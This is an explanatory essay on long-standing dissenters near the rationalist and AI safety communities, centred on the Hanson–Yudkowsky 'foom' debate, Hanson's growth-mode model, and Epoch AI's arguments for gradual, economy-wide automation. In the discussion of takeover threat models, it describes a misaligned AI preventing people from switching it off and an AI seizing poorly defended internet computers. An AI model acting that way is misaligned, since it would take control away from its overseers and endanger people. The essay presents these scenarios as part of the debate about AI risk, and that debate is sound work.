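# Long-standing dissenters close to the rationalist and AI safety communities

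## Who the dissenters are and what they share with the community

Since the mid-2000s, a loose network of bloggers, researchers and donors has taken seriously the idea that artificial intelligence will one day outdo people at nearly everything, and that this could go catastrophically wrong. The network includes three overlapping groups: rationalists, who gather around the website LessWrong and try to reason with fewer mistakes; effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good; and AI safety researchers, who try to keep advanced AI from causing great harm. They read the same forums and often depend on the same donors, so "the community" here refers to all three groups.

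Some people in that network agree that advanced AI will change the world but reject the conclusions others in the network draw from this. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that a single AI project was unlikely to take over the world suddenly. Researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, expect automation to spread through the whole economy over years. In April 2025 three of Epoch's staff, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all labour as soon as possible.

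### From one blog to a community

The community's history starts on Overcoming Bias, a blog that opened in November 2006. A few dozen people contributed, but Hanson, one of the dissenters, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wrote most of the posts. According to the blog's *About* page, its theme was how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking.

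Yudkowsky also wanted to develop future AI safety researchers. He had tried to do the research directly and had made less progress than he wanted. So, according to the wiki page *History of Less Wrong*, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills it would need, until there was a culture that could keep finding and training new researchers. In February 2009 he used his posts to seed a community blog, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. The parting seems to have been friendly. In a note from those weeks, reproduced in the *Timeline of the rationality community*, Yudkowsky mentions that he had revised the plans for the new site after discussing them with "Robin" and "Nick" (presumably the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom).

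LessWrong drew a large readership with Yudkowsky's daily essays, known as the Sequences. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019), the site then declined so far in 2015 and 2016 that some people called it dead, and a team under Oliver Habryka took over in 2017. Yudkowsky was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit he helped found. As MIRI's support grew, he could return to research, while other prominent writers left for their own blogs. *History of Less Wrong* calls part of this scattered readership the "rationalist movement".

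Effective altruism came to AI later. One adherent, who estimates that they were among the first thousand people interested in the movement, described the change in a comment on *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, a page of short posts by a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. They recalled that the movement first focused exclusively on global poverty. In a student group around 2015 to 2017, poverty was still the main concern, followed by animal welfare, with AI on the fringe. By 2025, they saw a "millennialist" movement preoccupied with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) within three to ten years. This is a disaffected member's description, and it leaves out much of the work the movement still funds.

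Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $4 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, to global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community itself, among other causes. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025).

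### The conclusions that most members share

The community has no formal creed, and its members disagree about nearly every detail. But four conclusions about AI recur so often in its writing that some members call them an orthodoxy, not always approvingly. These are that transformative AI may come soon, that progress towards it may be abrupt, that misalignment could end humanity, and that speeding AI up is therefore bad.

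Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level are called timelines, and a date means little unless the level is specified. Barnett uses a demanding definition of transformative AI from a well-known forecast that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy. It requires software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. On Cotra's rough figures, gross world product grew about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows at 2–3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would mean 20–30% a year, and at 20% the economy doubles in about four years. Barnett's median date for transformative AI in this sense is around 2045. Someone who uses AGI to mean a program that can do most office work might give a much earlier year without disagreeing with him.

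Abrupt progress in AI makes mistakes harder to correct. If abilities climb over a decade in many firms at once, people can see the early failures and respond to them, but if one system goes from ordinary to overwhelmingly powerful in a few weeks, its makers have to get it right the first time.

They have to get alignment right. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. A weak misaligned system is a nuisance that someone can switch off. The fear is that a more capable one could stop people from switching it off, leading to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects (the community calls either outcome an existential catastrophe). Misalignment does not cover harm done by people using an AI that obeys them perfectly, and this distinction matters for the dissenters. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, worries little about a violent AI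 takeover and more about AI concentrating power in a few hands.

Acceleration here means deliberately making AI development go faster, so the definition depends on intent. Epoch AI acknowledges on its *Our funding* page that many of its projects may help advance the state of the art, but adds that progress as such is not their goal. By that account, Epoch does not accelerate AI in this sense, and Mechanize does. The distinction is convenient for Epoch, and anybody who judges by effects rather than intentions will find it weak.

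The last conclusion follows from the three claims before it only if people would use the extra time to reduce the danger, and if that reduction would be worth what those alive now would lose through the delay. Dissenters can therefore reject the argument at several points. Hanson rejects the abruptness. Epoch's researchers mostly dispute the speed, both of AI's arrival and of what follows. Barnett thinks the risk of extinction is credible but small, and that the losses from delay would be large.

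### Robin Hanson

Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. *Robin Hanson*, a LessWrong wiki entry by Vladimir_Nesov, PotatoDumplings and Pablo, lists him as an associate professor and one of the blog Overcoming Bias's two primary authors. He came to the blog with a reputation in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. One of his projects, the Policy Analysis Market, caused a press storm in 2003. Hanson writes in an autobiographical note that the storm helped start an industry and tipped the decision to give him tenure in 2005, because his colleagues liked that senators had denounced him. He began blogging in November 2006, about when he became a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's Oxford centre for studying risks to humanity's survival.

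Hanson's ties to the community outlasted the 2009 split. When he wanted time to write a book in 2012, Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman, all well known in effective altruism or AI safety, joined him as co-bloggers. Shulman had contributed guest posts to the 2008 debate and later donated to Epoch, so he connects cases more than a decade apart. Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the matter again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. Two years later MIRI, the institute closest to the view Hanson was attacking, published the whole exchange as a free book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, with his name listed before Yudkowsky's.

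### Epoch AI and its four dissenters

Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models. They thought the field needed rigour in place of "hype and vibes", according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. A paper on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, brought them attention in early 2022, and that April they founded an organisation. They announced it on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, and on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for technical safety research. The seven founders named there were Sevilla, Besiroglu, Anson Ho, Marius Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim, Eduardo Infante-Roldán and Pablo Villalobos.

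The work had two strands. One gathered data on past progress in machine learning, tried to explain it, and extended the trends forward. The other used tools from economics and statistics to build quantitative models of when advanced AI would arrive and how fast. The trends were meant to supply parameters for the models, which would in turn show which trends were worth measuring. This is the community's own style of argument, with explicit numbers and stated assumptions, so readers could dispute an input without rejecting the method.

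Sevilla has directed Epoch throughout and did not join Mechanize. He has said he helped start Epoch to get more evidence on AI and AI risk, and that what he learned made him more sceptical of the risk.

Besiroglu co-founded Epoch and became its associate director. Erdil was a researcher there, and his tie to the community is mostly through Epoch. He appeared on its podcast with Sevilla and Besiroglu, and also in a long debate with Barnett. Barnett has the strongest ties to the forums, where he has posted for years, and *JWS's Shortform* listed him among the "Forum Posters of the Year". He says he has voiced doubts about the arguments for AI risk, and about proposals to pause AI, since at least 2023.

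### Whether Epoch was a safety organisation

After Mechanize launched, people argued about what Epoch had been. Some described it as a safety-focused organisation whose alumni had switched sides. Others answered that it had only ever tried to understand what was happening in AI.

The founding text fits the second description better. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* says the mission is to clarify "when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed". The founders hoped the answers would inform the decisions of grantmakers, policy-makers and technical researchers. They did not pledge to make AI safer or slow it down, and a founder could have hoped for AI to come quickly without contradicting the text.

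Epoch's collaborators and fundraising, however, gave donors reason to infer that it shared the usual worries about AI, though this was only an inference. Open Philanthropy, a close collaborator, filed its first grant to Epoch, *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Another close collaborator was the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in effective altruism that was also Epoch's fiscal sponsor, the legal home through which a young nonprofit can receive money. When Epoch sought donations on the EA Forum with its first impact report, it went further than it had at its launch, saying it wanted to "enable better governance" of the economic transition, partly by studying which levers could influence AI progress. Such research mainly interests people who might want to influence that progress.

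Epoch's later statements are firmer. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that the staff were split on whether advancing AI would benefit society and that the organisation was "decidedly neutral" on the question. He published this in June 2025, weeks after the row over Mechanize, so it is better evidence of Epoch's position by then than of how anyone understood its mission in 2022. Sevilla also wrote that two co-founders had left to create other organisations. Hobbhahn created Apollo Research, which works on AI safety and studies whether models scheme against their developers, and Besiroglu left with three other employees to create Mechanize. These departures bear on the earlier period because it is hard to see how both men could have agreed to a mission much narrower than the one in the announcement.

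On this evidence, Epoch was a forecasting group that safety funders paid for because they wanted its forecasts. That makes it part of the community but not a safety organisation, so outsiders could infer little from a person's job there about how dangerous they thought AI was.

### What makes a dissenter an inside dissenter

An inside dissenter shares the community's background, methods and venues but rejects one or more of its main conclusions. Background and venues are fairly easy to check because posts and employers are on record. Methods are vaguer, and all three come in degrees, so the definition needs to be tested on borderline cases.

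An alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong and expects transformative AI in 2060, when most colleagues say 2035, mostly still agrees with the community. The shared conclusion is only that transformative AI *may* come soon, and a median of 2060 leaves a real chance that it arrives by 2040. Barnett points out that a median of about 2050, on Cotra's definition, is still reasonable and that her forecast has not been falsified. Cotra made that forecast as a researcher at the community's largest funder, so a late date is hardly outside the community's range of views. The researcher becomes a dissenter only if the late date leads them to give up another shared view, such as the view that the benefits of slowing AI down outweigh the harms.

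A machine learning professor who thinks the worry is overblown but has never taken part in the forums is an outside critic. The professor may well be right, and might even make Hanson's argument word for word, but LessWrong readers can dismiss the professor as someone who has not read the literature. They would find it much harder to dismiss Hanson that way, because he was arguing with Yudkowsky before LessWrong existed.

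Former members are harder to classify. A sensible rule is to count an argument as inside dissent if the person was still taking part in the community when they made it. The early effective altruist who now finds the movement millennialist still qualified in 2025, because they turned up to make that argument. Barnett also qualifies. He left Epoch for a company that many in the community deplore, but he still defends his views on the EA Forum and considers himself an effective altruist. By his own estimate, he is one of "only a very small number of people" who have engaged deeply with the arguments for AI risk and still work to speed AI up. Nobody has counted them, but other examples do not come readily to mind. Besiroglu and Erdil qualify for the arguments they made at Epoch, but since then they have been closer to former colleagues with whom the community is still arguing.

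## Hanson's argument against a sudden takeover by one AI project

In *Setting the Stage*, a post of 18 November 2008, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would probably arrive within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over how it would be built. Hanson expected people to copy human brains into software before they programmed a mind directly, and Yudkowsky expected the reverse.

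Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about a local takeoff, or "foom", in which one AI project goes from ordinary ability to power over the rest of the world within days to months. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He estimated that Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10%. Even a 10% chance of one system ending up in charge of everything would make that system's goals very important.

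Hanson later described the scenario in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). A small team with one AI system and tiny resources on a global scale finds a big innovation in the system's software architecture, and the team and its AI then race ahead. The scenario requires that such an innovation exist and that the team keep the gains to itself, and Hanson doubted both.

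### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

Yudkowsky began with what he called optimisation, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Car parts put together at random will almost never make something that drives, so a working car is evidence that some process searched for one. Natural selection and human thought are both processes of this kind.

*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an optimization process from the things it designs. Natural selection produced cats, but cats do not change how natural selection works. Only a handful of developments, such as cells, DNA and sex, did change it, and biologists organise the history of life around them. Similarly, people have invented writing and science without redesigning their own brains, which have the same parts as those of the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would not have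 this limit, because whatever made it cleverer would also make it better at finding the next improvement, a loop called recursive self-improvement.

He compared the difference to pushing a wheelbarrow. A labourer who pushes at a constant speed *c* covers a distance *x* = *ct* in time *t*, a straight line on a graph. If the wheelbarrow's speed is instead proportional to how far it has already gone, so that *dx/dt* = *kx*, the distance grows exponentially. Yudkowsky thought that an AI working on itself would follow a curve that was flat below some threshold and explosive above it.

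A threshold would explain why earlier attempts had stalled. One of his examples was Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb but eventually stopped making progress. But a threshold also makes the theory hard to test in advance, because any amount of ordinary progress could occur before a system reaches it.

Yudkowsky took his precedents from biology. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. So an improvement in brains had already sped up design enormously. An older precedent is the first molecule that copied itself. It was tiny, but no other process on Earth was searching for better designs, and every living thing descends from it. Yudkowsky pointed out that there was nothing else for it to share improvements with, and the first AI project across the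 threshold might be in the same position.

Human evolution is weaker support for one project pulling ahead than it first appears. Yudkowsky himself says that skills built up over generations through language and writing, which are ways of sharing. Humans also pulled ahead as a whole species over many millennia, not as a single band. The first replicator did win alone, but it had no competitors, so it is a poor guide to an industry with many.

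Yudkowsky put the case more carefully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book of the debate. There he asked how much an AI gains by using its thinking to improve that thinking. If each round of improvement makes possible another at least as large, growth sustains itself, and if returns shrink quickly, it peters out. (Epoch's researchers later worked on a similar question with an equation for the returns to research.) Part of his evidence was that natural selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains over a very long period. This suggests that the benefits of bigger brains continued to outweigh the burdens, and that further gains did not suddenly become harder near the human level. That is a fair inference about brains, but it doesn't establish that an AI project would face similar returns, since its constraints are chips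 and experiments rather than calories and difficult births.

### Why Hanson expected many small insights

Hanson had opened the debate with *Fund UberTool?*, which asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering a business plan. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to spend millions on using them to make better tools, and to keep its main improvements to itself. It will continue until its costs are low enough for it to burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that tools that improve one another are common, but that the bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. No more than three such bursts in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

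He then offered the nearest real case he knew, that of the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would make his team better at building tools. Engelbart ran a skilled team on this plan for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. He had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anybody, and in great detail. He never suggested that his team might take over the world, and it did not come close to doing so. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

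Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones to be effective, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He made the same point about machines in general in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. A tractor can have thousands of parts, each relying on dozens of technologies, so even a spectacular improvement in one part usually does little for the tractor. An economy has far more parts, so it should improve even more smoothly. On this view, UberTool's secrecy is self-defeating because it cuts the company off from the users who would have found most of the improvements.

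Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". A mouse helps people work but leaves their brains as they were, so better tools do little to produce better toolmakers. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2013) put rough numbers on this reply. Writing might take up 2% of the work of research and development, so a perfect word processor could remove only that 2%, while the thinking inside an AI might make up 90% of the work.

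If a share *s* of a job becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. For the word processor that is about 1.02 times, and for the AI it is 10 times. Tenfold is a very large gain, but the AI cannot exceed it unless it can also speed up the remaining tenth of the job. Häggström saw this and was unsure what followed. He thought a cleverer AI might find ways round the outside bottlenecks, but wondered why better word processors had not helped their makers do the same. He leaned towards Yudkowsky through most of the debate but doubted that Yudkowsky had conclusively answered Hanson on this point.

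The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), went further than Hanson. He agreed that a superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places. But he was surprised that Hanson took the idea seriously, since very clever people do not seem able to make themselves cleverer, and self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Readers replied that a program might edit its own code, which people cannot do with their brains. One added that a process can level off far above anything human. Caplan's point about leveling off therefore does not help his case much without a reason to think growth would stop soon. Hanson's argument is better on this point because it does not depend on a limit to machine intelligence.

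### Sharing and trade between projects

Even a big breakthrough need not give one project control if others can copy it or buy its products. In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson listed fifteen factors that determine how far the best firm in an industry gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens when success depends on a few crucial design choices, when earlier wins help a firm win again, or when the first firm to arrive can seize something valuable cheaply. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors build to the same standards, and when firms need each other's products, because a winner's gains then also go to its suppliers.

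Most of the narrowing factors are familiar from ordinary business. An AI company that buys its chips and electricity and sells to the public cannot easily keep all its gains, and its rivals can study its products.

Yudkowsky accepted the factors after Hanson reworded a sentence that seemed to equate dominance with unfriendliness. Yudkowsky thought a mind much more powerful than any other could be perfectly friendly if it had good values. He added that competitors with very different designs would find it harder to use each other's improvements. Projects that think they are racing for a single enormous prize, and that want different things from it, would also share less than scientists who merely want to publish first. Finally, an AI might not have to trade, because it could take over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

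Theft is the more serious problem for Hanson's argument. His factors describe firms that pay for what they use, and a project that steals what it needs would not enrich any suppliers. But a project would have to be well ahead before it could steal on that scale and keep what it stole, and Hanson saw no reason to think that AIs would build on early wins more than human teams with good tools do. So the reply works only if Yudkowsky is right about recursive self-improvement.

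### Who gained from earlier jumps

Hanson argued from history that the big jumps have become less lopsided over time, with the pioneers keeping a smaller share of the gains. One form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals on Earth. Humans displaced other apes, but the groups that began farming and industry did far less to shut everybody else out. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people shared more standards. If that trend continued, the pioneers of the next jump would keep an even smaller share.

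In a comment on Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky asked what distinguished Engelbart's case from the two occasions when a takeover of the world had succeeded, and said he was not thinking of farming or industry. He seems to have meant the origin of life and the rise of human brains. He thought a self-improving AI belonged with those, though he compared it directly only to the dawn of life. With two cases on each side, the conclusion about AI depends almost entirely on whether it is more like farming and industry or more like the origin of life and the rise of human brains.

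The spread of farming and industry was not as gentle as the comparison may suggest. Farmers pushed hunters off most of the good land, and countries that industrialised early came to rule much of the world for a time. Hanson did not deny that some groups gained much more than others, but he argued that no small team took everything.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this comparison at Jane Street in 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Hanson wrote afterwards in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key issue was how big and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general would be. If there are only a few large insights, a team that finds one might find the next before anybody else does, but no team can collect enough alone if there are thousands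 of small ones. This is probably the clearest statement of their disagreement, which is about a factual question that nobody knew how to answer in 2011.

### Which abstractions deserve trust

The two men also disagreed about how to think about something that has never happened. Hanson preferred concepts that many researchers had already tried on many other cases. He wrote that economists had spent decades testing their ideas about growth, while Yudkowsky relied on abstractions he had worked out himself and few other analysts had adopted. Hanson therefore thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that these abstractions were useful.

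Hanson explained what he meant by an abstraction in a post about a hammer. To work out how hard a hammer is to carry, we need its weight and volume and can ignore its colour, but we need the colour to judge it as a wall decoration. No single description captures what is important about the hammer for every purpose. The obvious differences between AI and farming therefore don't rule out comparing them, provided the two are alike in the respects that affect growth.

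Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that most of the difficulty in comparing things is choosing the respects in which to compare them. A person can predict that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock because other people have died from it. Somebody who understands what the poison does to nerves and muscles could predict it without having seen a case. He thought only this second, mechanical kind of reasoning could deal with a new sort of thing. In his view, using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion.

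*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later post, gives another argument against relying on trends. People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, and they can correct for this by looking at how long similar projects took. This correction works because we know which way people err, so its success does not show that extending a trend is a good way to predict things in general.

Both complaints about method have some merit. Yudkowsky's mechanism explains why a takeoff might happen, but it had few past successes, and because its strength is unknown, it can be made to yield nearly any takeoff speed. Hanson's concepts had a much better record in economics, but that record was for firms and countries made up of people. He also did not always use tested tools, since his best-known calculation about the future used a model that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried before.

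### The growth-mode calculation

In that calculation, from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) treated two million years of economic history as three long periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. In his May 2000 revision, he fitted the model to 54 estimates of world product, the total value of everything people produce. The estimates for the distant past are really population estimates, since nearly everybody lived close to subsistence.

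He combined the periods with a formula from economics. If an old and a new way of producing things would yield *x* and *y* separately, together they yield

(*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>

where *a* governs how abruptly the new way takes over. At *a* = 1 the two simply add up, and a larger *a* gives a sharper switch. The best fit for the arrival of farming was 2.4, which is quite sharp, probably because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, a very gradual change, in which better farming also freed workers for factories.

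The forecast depends on how long output took to double in each period. Hanson also included an earlier period for comparison, the growth of animal brains, although this was not economic growth.

| Period | Doubling time | Speed-up over the period before | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
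| Farming | 909 years | about 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

The last column takes only a division. Growth under farming was about 246 times as fast as under hunting (224,000 ÷ 909). If the next period beats industry by the same factor, output will double in 6.3 ÷ 246 years, or about 1.3 weeks. The other speed-ups give just over two weeks. (Rounding in the published doubling times accounts for small differences.)

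In Hanson's example of such a change, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous value (from 3% to about 3.2%, for instance). Within six years, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

The agreement between 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks makes the forecast seem more precise than it is. Hanson also fitted a simpler model, a sum of four exponential terms, which has the same number of adjustable parameters and fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. But its estimates of the next doubling time range from 0.05 years (about 18 days) to four years. Hanson preferred the model with the narrow range. However, when he fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted the next century's growth better. It predicted that world product would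 grow 35-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold, and the actual growth was 37-fold.

The 6.3-year doubling time is also a problem. Industry should reach it once its slow takeover is complete, and in the model the halfway point of that takeover is 2020. At the halfway point the growth rate should be about the average of the old and new rates, or 5–6% a year, but the world economy grows at 2–3%. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson instead used the observed doubling time of 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, but still gave the next doubling time as a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives about three weeks to three months, so the shorter range seems to come from the older 6.3-year figure.

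Even if industry's true doubling time is 25 years, the projected growth is far faster than any economists have measured. Industry's speed-up over farming would then be only about 36 times. If the next jump is that size, output will double about every eight months, and if it is as large as the jump from hunting to farming, output will double every five weeks.

The larger uncertainty is whether the pattern will continue at all. Häggström objected that a few jumps are too small a sample and that Hanson offers little in the way of a mechanism for why the next should resemble them. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, makes the same criticism but accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. Hanson was also cautious, writing in the abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) that the data "weakly" suggest a new mode within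 a century. During the 2008 debate, he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

The model is even less precise about timing. The predicted date of the jump is 1976, 1996, or one of several dates between 2067 and 2120, depending on what is assumed to stay constant from one period to the next. Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates were more reliable than its dates.

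Hanson thinks that machines able to do most human mental work could produce the fastest growth in history, even if none of them were cleverer than people. Factories can turn out machine workers much faster than parents can raise children, computing gets cheaper much faster than the economy grows, and more people will work on improving computers as more of the economy runs on them. This growth would happen across the whole economy, and the growth model doesn't cover who owns the machines, so someone could accept every number in the table and still think that one project would end up with everything. Hanson doubts that outcome because of his arguments about small insights and sharing.

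### AI as humanity's descendants

A world with many competing AIs may not be safe for people. In Hanson's scenario, machines might eventually take over every job, and wages would fall below what most people could live on. He thought humans could still live comfortably if they owned even a little land or a few shares, whose value would rise about as fast as the economy. His conclusion depends on the machines continuing to respect human property.

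Hanson argued in the IEEE Spectrum article that wars happen mostly between separate nations and ethnic groups, not between people who differ but live and trade together. Nobody fears, for example, that short people will murder tall people in their sleep. For the same reason, he thought, robots that were well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate us. However, he was mainly imagining emulations of human brains, which would start out with human feelings and human friends. The comparison may not hold for an AI built in some other way, since tall and short people have nearly everything else in common.

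Hanson's other reason is about values, and it would still apply if he were wrong about takeoff. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a page on his university website, lists an August 2023 interview headlined "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". Hanson thinks of advanced AIs as humanity's descendants, who will inherit much from us and then change. In his 2008 post *Two Visions of Heritage*, he described what each generation passes on as a growing stock of innovations, including beliefs and values, and he expected the values to keep changing as the stock grew. Our great-grandchildren, biological or not, may well have values that we would find strange or repellent, but few people think this gives us the right to control them for ever.

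Yudkowsky wanted the first powerful AI to have values that people would endorse on reflection, and he thought that almost any other values would lead to a future with little of worth in it. On his view, calling AIs our "descendants" assumes too much, because children inherit most of what their parents care about without anyone having to design it in, whereas an AI could in principle pursue something no human has ever wanted. Hanson can answer that AIs made by people, for people's purposes, will inherit a lot, but how much they inherit is a factual question that tolerance towards the future does not settle. Accepting that future generations will have different values also does not commit anyone to accepting that AIs may kill them.

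Hanson's two arguments need to be judged separately. His argument about takeoff is a forecast, which evidence could in principle refute. His argument about descendants is partly about how much weight people today should give to their own values, and someone who thinks a sudden AI takeoff is very likely could still agree with him on that.

### How the two sides have fared

Neither man foresaw how AI would develop. Hanson accepted the opinion of most older researchers that programming a mind directly was many decades away, and estimated that brain emulation would take about two to six decades. That range starts in 2028, so his estimate could still prove right. But nobody has emulated a human brain, and large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, already do much of the mental work he expected emulations to be the first to do. Yudkowsky expected programmers to build AI directly,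 based on an understanding of how minds work, but the makers of language models have had great success without much of that understanding.

Yudkowsky admitted part of this in 2021, when he wrote that deep learning, the method behind language models, had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier during the 2010s than the picture he had argued to Hanson. He concluded that reality could be more extreme than the part of his theory he was surest of, and that an AI might improve a long way just from more computing power before it began to improve itself. He did not treat this as support for Hanson's side. A supporter of Hanson could reply that the progress took huge quantities of human writing, chips and money, rather than one small team's insight into the nature of thought. Both readings are fair. The admission is about how fast AI would advance, which Hanson also got wrong, and it does not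 settle who would control the result.

Hanson lost a bet that OpenAI's GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion in customer revenue before 2025. *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language* (2020), a question opened that August on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved against him. The loss counts against his judgement of how soon AI would be useful, but not against his account of how AI would develop. It may even support that account slightly, because OpenAI sold access to its models to anyone who would pay, whereas UberTool planned to sell almost nothing until it could dominate most industries.

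The bet also bears on advice Hanson had given the year before. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because we would know more about the problem later and resources spent in 2019 would no longer be available. That is sensible if there will be plenty of warning and time. The argument against foom is a reason to expect warning, but not a reason to expect that we have decades, and language models were a large business within a few years.

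The evidence so far favours Hanson on concentration. According to Epoch AI's 2026 data insight on GPT-4's lead, first place on its index of AI capabilities changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about four months. Both figures suggest that information leaks between projects, which was one of the factors Hanson listed. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also argued that progress would be gradual, with a slow takeoff.

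But neither figure shows what will happen once AI systems are better than people at AI research. Yudkowsky predicted a sharp change above a threshold and never claimed that the lead would be large below it, so a close race among many projects before that point is compatible with both his theory and Hanson's.

A four-month lead could also matter much more if AI progress sped up. At today's pace, a follower four months behind has a slightly worse product. If the leader's abilities doubled every two weeks, about as fast as the whole economy doubles in Hanson's forecast, that follower would be more than eight doublings behind, with less than 1/250 of the leader's ability. Hanson could reply that copying would get faster too. If AIs also did the work of catching up, the lag might shrink from months to days, and the leader's advantage would be no greater than it is now. Whether the lag shrinks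 depends largely on how much the leader still needs outside chips, data and customers when growth speeds up, because a project that needs them has to keep letting others see and use what it makes.

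## The Epoch researchers' argument for broad automation and slower takeoff

Several Epoch researchers also expect AI to change the world by spreading through the economy, but they argue from present-day economic data, whereas Hanson relied on jumps in the distant past. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the case most fully in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think AI will eventually outperform people at nearly all economically valuable work, and that the economy could then grow at least ten times as fast as it does today. But they doubt that AI will take over research before other work, or that AI systems improving their own software in a data centre would get very far without help from the rest of the economy.

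Supporters of the view that Erdil and Barnett oppose include the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which were fields of research. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the effect on scientific progress might "surpass everything else". Erdil and Barnett complain that nobody has backed this view with a rigorous economic argument.

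Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate ordinary work before research, taking over jobs gradually over several years or even decades. This order matters for safety as well as for economics. AI would displace many workers before it transformed science, and governments would probably have had to respond by then. If research were automated first, a few laboratories could build far more capable systems while most people's working lives hardly changed.

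### How much growth comes from research

Erdil and Barnett begin with the United States between 1988 and 2022, when labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year. Of that, 0.8 points were growth in total factor productivity, the extra output that more capital and labour cannot account for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points to research by private firms, and the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that public research contributed a similar amount. Research therefore accounts for about 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of productivity growth. About half of productivity growth came from capital deepening, or more equipment and buildings per worker.

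They then argue that the owner of a very capable AI would earn far more by automating ordinary work than by automating research. In the US economy, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, which they put at roughly five times the effect of 1% more research. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, and other firms capture most of the benefit of a research laboratory's discoveries.

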